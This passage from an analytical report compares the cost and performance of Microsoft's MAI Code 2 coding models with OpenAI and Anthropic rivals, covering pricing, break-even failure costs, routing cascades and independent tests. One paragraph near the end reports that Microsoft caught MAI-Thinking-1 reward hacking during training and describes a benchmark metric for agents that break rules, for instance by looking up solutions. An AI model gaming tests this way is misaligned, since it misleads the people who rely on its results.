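Opus 5.5 therefore used roughly two and a half times as many tokens. The price difference matters more, but alone it would have reduced the cost only to an eighth, or 79 cents. The difference in token use accounts for the rest.

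MAI Code 2 costs less per task than GPT-6.1 Sol because its tokens are cheaper, even though it seems to need more of them. Sol costs four times as much per token, so MAI Code 2 would have cost 19 cents per task if it had used as many tokens as Sol. It actually cost 31 cents, which means it used about 60 percent more tokens.

Caching makes both estimates less exact. Cached input costs 5 percent of the normal input price for Sol and Opus 5.5, but 10 percent for 1.1 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic also charge 25 percent more than the input price for tokens that Copilot stores in the cache. GitHub lists no such charge for Microsoft's model.

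If MAI Code 2 has the same caching terms as 1.1 Flash, a task with a million cached input tokens, 60,000 new ones and 20,000 output tokens costs 13 cents with MAI Code 2, 45 cents with Sol and 90 cents with Opus 5.5. If the benchmark tasks had a similar mix, MAI Code 2 used about 40 percent more tokens than Sol, and Opus 5.5 used about three times as many as MAI Code 2. With a larger share of cached tokens, the token estimates for MAI Code 2 and Sol would be closer together.

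Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol are easier to compare, because Opus 5.5 costs exactly twice as much for every type of token, including cached ones. Its tasks cost 8.3 times as much, so it used about four times as many tokens as Sol.

Opus 5.5 used an unusually large number of tokens, and the maximum reasoning setting is a likely reason. Cognition got its best FrontierCode result from Opus 5.5 at medium effort, so developers may not need the maximum setting to get good work from it. If Opus 5.5 had used only as many tokens as Sol, a task would have cost $1.52, and MAI Code 2 would cost 20 percent as much instead of 5 percent. For someone who uses Opus 5.5 at a lower setting, MAI Code 2 probably costs between 5 and 20 percent as much.

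The comparison with Haiku 5.5 has a similar weakness. Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna have the same token prices for inputs of up to 100,000 tokens, yet Haiku's tasks cost four times as much as Luna's in Microsoft's test. Either Haiku used far more tokens, or many of its requests passed the 100,000-token threshold, where its price rises fivefold. If Microsoft used GitHub's rates and both models used the same number of tokens, billing about three quarters of Haiku's tokens at the higher rate would explain the whole difference.

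Microsoft recommends Flash for explanations and small edits, which rarely need 100,000 tokens of input. On such jobs Haiku 5.5 may cost about as much as Luna, and Flash's saving over Haiku 5.5 could be closer to 35 percent than to 84 percent.

Flash probably used more tokens than Luna. Its tasks cost 5.2 cents each, but if its promotional price is half of Luna's, they would have cost 4 cents each had it used the same number of tokens.

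### After May 17, 2027

The table shows how the comparison changes if Microsoft's prices double and everything else stays the same. This assumes that Flash's promotion ends on the same day as MAI Code 2's.

| | Promotional price | List price |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, cost per task | $0.309 | $0.618 |
| Share of GPT-6.1 Sol's cost | 41% | 81% |
| Share of Claude Opus 5.5's cost | 5% | 10% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, cost per task | $0.052 | $0.104 |
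| Share of GPT-6 Luna's cost | 65% | 130% |
| Share of Claude Haiku 5.5's cost | 16% | 33% |

At list price, after the promotion, MAI Code 2 is still far cheaper than Opus 5.5 but loses most of its price advantage over GPT-6.1 Sol. Microsoft AI promises "Production quality at less than half the price" in its announcement, but compared with Sol, that price claim is true only during the promotion. Flash is about a third cheaper than Luna during the promotion and 30 percent more expensive afterward.

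In June 2026, the Pro plan gave individual subscribers 1,500 credits a month, worth $15. That allowance would pay for 48 benchmark-sized tasks with MAI Code 2 at the promotional price and 24 at list price. It would pay for 19 tasks with GPT-6.1 Sol and two with Opus 5.5.

However, rival prices will probably change within six months. GitHub charges $4 per million input tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but $2 for the newer GPT-6 Sol. Anthropic cut the price of its small model from $1 for Haiku 4.5 to 10 cents for Haiku 5.5, for inputs below the threshold. If OpenAI cut the price of its Sol models by another 20 percent before May, MAI Code 2 at list price would cost about the same per task.

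Microsoft could also replace MAI Code 2 with a successor before anyone pays the list price. The promotion lasts 181 days, longer than either of Microsoft's earlier coding models stayed in Copilot. Temporary discounts are common in Copilot. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, was half price there until December 1.

A company choosing a model for the next few months can reasonably use the promotional price, but one building a product around MAI Code 2 or budgeting for all of 2027 should use the list price.

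### When the cheaper model pays

A cheaper model can cost more overall if it fails more often, because someone has to find and repair the failures. Whether it saves money depends on the saving per task, the difference in failure rates and the cost of each failure.

Over 1,000 tasks at the promotional price, MAI Code 2 would cost $309 and Opus 5.5 $6,306, a saving of $5,997. MAI Code 2's average pass rate is 2.1 points lower, so it would fail about 21 more tasks. The two models cost the same overall if each of those extra failures costs

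5,997 ÷ 21 = $286

MAI Code 2 is the better choice if a failure costs less than $286, which is almost three hours of work for a developer whose time costs $100 an hour.

On SWE-Atlas tasks, MAI Code 2 is 14.4 points behind, so it would fail 144 more tasks out of 1,000. The break-even point falls to $42, or 25 minutes of the developer's time. This assumes that the average costs also apply to SWE-Atlas. If Opus 5.5 uses more tokens than average to explore a large codebase, the saving per task is larger and the break-even point is higher.

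| Comparison | Extra failures per 1,000 tasks | Break-even cost of a failure, promotional price | Break-even cost of a failure, list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, all four benchmarks | 21 | $286 | $271 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, SWE-Atlas only | 144 | $42 | $40 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, all four benchmarks | 9 | $50 | $16 |

The end of the promotion barely affects the choice between MAI Code 2 and Opus 5.5, because the saving remains large. It affects the choice between MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol much more, because the saving falls from $452 to $143 per 1,000 tasks and the break-even point falls from half an hour of the developer's time to less than ten minutes.

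The figures for Sol are also the least reliable in the table, because the 0.9-point difference in pass rates is within the likely margin of error. If the true difference were 2 points, the break-even cost of a failure would be $23 during the promotion and $7 afterwards. If the models were equally good, MAI Code 2 would be the better choice however much a failure cost.

By the same method, Flash looks better at list price than its cost per task suggests. It would cost $24 more than GPT-6 Luna per 1,000 tasks, but its pass rate is 5.9 points higher, so it would fail 59 fewer of them. Flash is therefore worth the extra money if a failure costs more than 41 cents, the price of about 15 seconds of a developer's time. Even if Copilot CLI accounts for 4 points of the lead, the break-even point is only $1.26 per failure. A difference of a few cents per task matters mainly to companies that run huge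 numbers of tasks with little human involvement.

All these calculations treat every failure as equally expensive, which is rarely true. Suppose MAI Code 2 adds gift cards to the online shop and breaks the checkout page. The tests catch the fault, and the developer loses a few minutes on another attempt. If the model instead fails to update the monthly sales report, the shop may count some revenue twice for half a year, and the repair could cost thousands of dollars. Paying $6 more for Opus 5.5 makes sense for changes where such a fault is likely to go unnoticed.

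Where tests catch most failures, a developer can combine the models by starting with MAI Code 2 and giving only the failed tasks to Opus 5.5. MAI Code 2 fails 36.8 percent of the benchmark tasks, so the average cost is

0.309 + 0.368 × 6.306 = $2.63

That is 58 percent less than using Opus 5.5 for everything, and at list price the average is still only $2.94. If the tests catch every failure, this approach should solve at least as many tasks as Opus 5.5 alone, because Opus 5.5 attempts every task that MAI Code 2 fails. The saving will be smaller if the failed tasks are harder than average and use more tokens, or if the developer has to check each result by hand.

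### How Microsoft explains the prices

Microsoft AI's explanation, in its November announcement, is that it built the models to prioritise the coding work its customers do. This is plausible, because a model that doesn't have to be good at research science can probably be smaller and cheaper to run. But outsiders can't check how much this specialisation saves without knowing the models' sizes.

For the first generation, Microsoft pointed to shorter answers on easy requests and to more efficient training and operation. In August, Microsoft AI also credited its optimisation of the model in hundreds of thousands of Copilot practice environments.

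Microsoft probably used these methods for the Code 2 models too, but the cost figures suggest that short answers are not the main reason for MAI Code 2's low cost. It appears to use more tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol, so its cost advantage over Sol must come from a lower price per token.

Microsoft probably sets its list prices largely by the competition, so a low price does not necessarily mean that a model is cheap to run. In June, GitHub charged exactly the same for MAI-Code-1-Flash as for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, including cached input. MAI Code 1.1 Flash has the same three rates as GPT-5.6 Luna, and MAI Code 2's list price matches that of GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's mid-range model. Microsoft's running costs are unlikely to have led to the same prices each time.

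Microsoft may therefore be able to afford the promotional price easily, or it may be losing money on it. Either could make commercial sense, because when developers choose Microsoft's models, the company gains experience and more users, and depends less on suppliers that can raise their prices. If it still trains on requests from Copilot users on individual plans, new users on those plans also provide training data for the next model.

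## After the launch: newer rivals, outside tests and users' reports

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol reached Copilot on November 17, 2026, the same day as MAI Code 2. Microsoft says MAI Code 2 nearly matches the performance of GPT-6.2 Sol's predecessor, GPT-6.1 Sol.

According to GitHub's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol now available* (2026), GPT-6.2 Sol caught nearly twice as many real issues as GPT-6.1 Sol in early testing of code review (checking proposed changes for faults), and its findings remained accurate. GitHub does not describe the test or give the number of issues. The ratio implies that GPT-6.1 Sol missed nearly half of the real issues or more, since GPT-6.2 Sol could at most have found all of them.

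None of Microsoft's four benchmarks tests code review directly, so the result can't be converted into a score on them. But a model that finds more faults in other people's code will probably find more in its own, so GPT-6.2 Sol may well have a larger lead over MAI Code 2 than GPT-6.1 Sol's 0.9 points. GitHub also reports that GPT-6.2 Sol uses fewer tokens in code review. If it has GPT-6.1 Sol's price and uses 20 percent fewer tokens on coding tasks too, a task would cost about 61 cents, the same as with MAI Code 2 after the promotion.

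### Other models missing from Microsoft's tables

GPT-6.2 Sol and the larger GPT-6.2 Astra arrived in Copilot together. GitHub had added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon the week before (GitHub, 2026). Microsoft's tables omit all four models, and none has a known score on the benchmark editions Microsoft used.

Fable 5.2 does have a result on a newer edition, Terminal-Bench 4.1. GitHub (2026) reports that Copilot Fusion Max, a system that combines several models, scored 71.2 percent there, 5.4 points ahead of both Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. The two Anthropic models therefore scored about 65.8 percent each. Fusion Max cost 88 percent less than Fable 5.2 and 57 percent less than Opus 5.5, so Fable 5.2 cost about three and a half times as much as Opus 5.5 for the same score:

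(1 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.88) = 3.6

Microsoft claims that MAI Code 2 costs 5 percent as much as Opus 5.5. On this evidence, the company could have advertised an even smaller percentage against Fable 5.2, so leaving that model out of the comparison did not make MAI Code 2 look cheaper than it is.

The rivals that Microsoft did include were good choices in October, when they were the hardest models to beat on value. Cognition's chart of score against cost on FrontierCode 2.0, which predates the four newcomers, put Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku and GPT-6.1 Sol on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other model beat them on both measures. Cognition singled out GPT-6.1 Sol as particularly strong for its cost.

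The four newer models are also harder to get. They require at least the Pro+ plan, while MAI Code 2 comes with the cheaper Pro plan. Fable 5.2 also requires data retention by default, so companies that refuse data retention can't use it. At other companies, an administrator has to switch the model on before developers can use it.

### Independent tests

As of early December 2026, there are no known independent benchmark results for MAI Code 2 or MAI Code 2 Flash. Aleinikov noted on November 19 that Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, had not yet listed MAI Code 2. TrustList found no outside test of either model.

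Artificial Analysis ranks coding agents on an index of three equally weighted benchmarks, with three attempts at each task. The current version has 132 tasks from FrontierCode 2.0, 66 from Terminal-Bench 4.1 and 124 questions about codebases from SWE-Atlas. This would be a harder test for MAI Code 2 than Microsoft's own. Two of the benchmarks are newer versions of ones where it came close to Opus 5.5 or beat it, but the third is part of SWE-Atlas, where it was furthest behind. SWE-Atlas also makes up a third of the index, compared with a quarter of Microsoft's average. MAI Code 2 would probably score well below 96 percent of Opus 5.5's result.

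The index would also test the claims about cost, because Artificial Analysis measures tokens, time and dollars per task. Microsoft's average of $6.31 per task for Opus 5.5 looks high, but Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) makes it more credible. It reports $11.42 per task for the same model in Claude Code, also at maximum effort. The tasks differ, so the two amounts are not directly comparable, but both show that Opus 5.5 is very expensive at that setting.

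The index also reports a reward-hacking rate, the share of attempts that would have passed but score zero because the agent broke the rules, for instance by looking up the solution. Microsoft caught MAI-Thinking-1 reward hacking during training and took steps to stop it. A low rate for MAI Code 2 would be evidence that such steps work outside Microsoft's own environments.

### Users' reports

Aleinikov reports that Microsoft's price claim drew more than 500 points and 330 comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and describes the engineers there as cautious until Artificial Analysis has tested the model. Their caution is about the evidence for Microsoft's claims, so it is little indication of how well the model writes code.

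Opinions of the first generation were more pointed. In a June Hacker News thread on MAI-Code-1-Flash, one developer called small models such as Haiku 4.5 "cute" but thought they wasted expensive time in serious coding. The same person had cancelled Copilot the day before over its new usage-based prices. This is one person's impression, and MAI Code 2 belongs to a larger class of model. The best measurements from daily use still come from Xu's summer experiment, in which Copilot assigned models to users. That experiment also covers only the first generation.

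Measured trials are rare partly because they need many tasks. If a team gives two models the same 20 tasks and one solves three more, chance could easily explain the difference. The team would need about 90 tasks per model to make chance an unlikely explanation for a 14.4-point gap like the one Microsoft reported on SWE-Atlas. At Microsoft's average costs, 90 tasks would come to $28 with MAI Code 2 and $568 with Opus 5.5, and someone would still have to judge 180 results.

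The version of Visual Studio Code that GitHub described in mid-November has an experimental feature that lets an agent find the available models, run them against each other and summarise the results. Developers can use it to compare MAI Code 2 with a rival on code from their own projects, though they still need to check the agent's summary.

### The service incident of November 25

GitHub's *MAI Code 2 Degredation* (2026) records a fault that made MAI Code 2 less available in Copilot and code editors. GitHub posted the first notice at 11:58 UTC on November 25 and declared the incident over at 12:03. It blamed an upstream model provider, advised users to pick another model or select Auto in the meantime, and promised a detailed analysis of the cause.

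The fault may have lasted longer than five minutes. GitHub announced that it was investigating and named the cause in the same minute, so it had probably known of the problem for a while. The number of failed requests is also unknown.

Flash had its own availability problem on November 18. Two incidents in nine days are too few to judge either model's reliability, especially so soon after a launch, but they show that Microsoft can still have outages when it owns both Copilot and the models. An outage may stop an unattended agent in the middle of a job, while a developer in a chat window can switch models within seconds.

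### The case for "good enough" models

*At Ignite, Microsoft Makes the Case for “Good Enough” Coding Models* (Smith, 2026) describes Microsoft's strategy as a bet that software teams need affordable models for particular tasks more than the strongest model for every job. Suleyman similarly told Reuters that developing specialised technology for each field helps Microsoft cut costs while it catches up with rivals, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*微软发布自研编程AI模型MAI Code 2，正面挑战OpenAI和Anthropic*, 2026).

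The argument depends on what share of a developer's requests are hard. If most are easy enough for any current model, the strongest model produces the same result on those at a higher price. A company that uses Opus 5.5 for everything pays that higher price on every request but gets better results only on the hard ones.

Microsoft had already applied this idea to computer security. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier*, from July 2026, describes a system in which the small model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash was designed to handle up to 90 percent of tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 handled the exceptionally hard ones. Together the two models ranked first on the security benchmark CyberGym, scoring 12 points higher than Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost.

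With the same division of labour in coding, and Microsoft's average costs, MAI Code 2 would do 90 percent of the tasks and Opus 5.5 the other 10 percent:

0.9 × 0.309 + 0.1 × 6.306 = $0.91 per task

That is 86 percent less than using Opus 5.5 throughout. Opus 5.5 would still account for more than two thirds of the bill. Sending it five more tasks in every hundred would add about $30, slightly more than the $28 that would be added when MAI Code 2's price doubles after the promotion.

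The main objection is that a bad change can cost far more than the tokens used to make it. The break-even figures show that MAI Code 2 can make up the cost of many cheap failures but few expensive ones. A task that fails after three hours also wastes the time of whoever was waiting for it, and Microsoft says the model is not yet tuned for very long agent tasks.

Both sides can be right about different requests, but developers often can't tell in advance which requests are hard. Microsoft and GitHub address this by having software choose the model, a technique known as routing.

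### Auto and Copilot Fusion

Microsoft AI added MAI-Code-1-Flash to Auto, Copilot's older routing option, when the model came out in June. It is unclear whether Auto also picks the Code 2 models.

The newer option is Copilot Fusion, which GitHub launched on October 28. It combines Auto's method of selecting a model with an experimental system called HydraFusion, which can have several models work on one request. GitHub (2026) describes three ways in which Fusion can handle a task:

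- Single: one model does the whole task.
- Cascade: an efficient model produces a draft, and a judge model either accepts it or passes the task to a stronger model, which starts afresh.
- Critique: one model produces a draft, a second model reviews it without being able to edit anything, and the first model revises its work if the reviewer asks for changes.

According to GitHub (2026), HydraFusion chose among these by estimating a task's needs for reasoning, code generation, debugging and tool use, then looking for the cheapest arrangement that would be good enough. In the critique workflow, it took the reviewer from a different model family, which makes sense because models trained on similar data may share blind spots.

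Users choose one of three effort levels. Fusion Standard is for everyday coding, High for challenging tasks and Max for the most demanding ones. GitHub added MAI Code 2 to Fusion Standard on November 17. It did not mention adding Flash to any level.

If a developer asks Fusion Standard to add gift cards to an online shop, it might choose a cascade with MAI Code 2 as the first model. If MAI Code 2 changes the checkout page but breaks refunds, and the judge detects the error, a stronger model starts again from the original code. The developer pays for each model used at that model's rate, less a temporary 30 percent discount for paid plans. If MAI Code 2 instead leaves out the monthly sales report and all the tests pass, the judge may accept the draft, and the stronger model then never works on the task.

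The quality of a cascade therefore depends heavily on the judge. Suppose a cheap model would fail 100 of 1,000 everyday tasks. A stronger model would fail 25 of those 100 and another 25 that the cheap model gets right, or 50 in all. If the judge catches 80 of the cheap model's failures, 20 slip through, and the stronger model fails a quarter of the 80 it receives. The total is

20 + 20 = 40 failures

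which is better than the stronger model alone. If the judge catches only 40 of the failures, 60 slip through and the stronger model fails 10 of the rest, for a total of 70. These numbers are invented, but they show why routing can either answer the objection to cheap models or leave it standing.

Fusion may also bring MAI Code 2 many users who never choose it, because administrators can make Fusion the default for a whole company at any effort level. When Fusion gives a task to MAI Code 2 instead of an OpenAI or Anthropic model, Microsoft does not have to pay either company for that task. GitHub has not announced how often Fusion Standard picks MAI Code 2.

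### Does routing work?

GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* (2026) reports that HydraFusion matched or beat Claude Opus 5 at a lower estimated cost in the company's own early controlled offline evaluations. Artificial Analysis then ran Fusion Max on its coding index in October.

| Agent | Index score | FrontierCode score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Fusion Max | 60 | 51 | $5.59 |
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 62 | 56 | $11.42 |
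| Devin Fusion with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna | 62 | 54 | $8.00 |

Fusion Max came within two points of Opus 5.5 at about half the cost and using about half the tokens. It had the highest Terminal-Bench score of the agents compared, 71, but was weaker on FrontierCode and the SWE-Atlas questions. It also later beat Opus 5.5 by 5.4 points on Terminal-Bench 4.1, though with 66 tasks, that lead amounts to fewer than four tasks.

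Devin Fusion, Cognition's routing system, is the closest published parallel to what Microsoft proposes. It pairs an expensive model with GPT-6 Luna, the small OpenAI model that Microsoft says Flash outperforms. The pair matched Opus 5.5's index score at 30 percent lower cost. If Flash is as good as Microsoft says, pairing Opus 5.5 with Flash should work about as well.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of routing, because Opus 5.5 ran in a different harness and at maximum effort. Cognition's FrontierCode results suggest that maximum effort is not always the best setting. Some of the saving may come from avoiding it. A test of Fusion against Opus 5.5 at medium effort, with both in Copilot CLI, would show how much the routing contributes.

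The results also cover a version of Fusion that does not include MAI Code 2. Artificial Analysis tested Fusion Max, which used only Anthropic and OpenAI models at the time. Microsoft's model joined Fusion Standard three weeks later. The evidence for Standard is a testimonial from an engineer at the telecommunications company AT&T, who says it saves tokens because developers used to pick a powerful model for a hard task and forget to switch back. GitHub published the testimonial without figures, before MAI Code 2 was added.

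A company could measure the difference itself by running the same tasks through Fusion Standard with and without MAI Code 2, then comparing the bills and the number of changes that needed rework. Administrators can set this up because Copilot lets them remove a model from Fusion without blocking it elsewhere.
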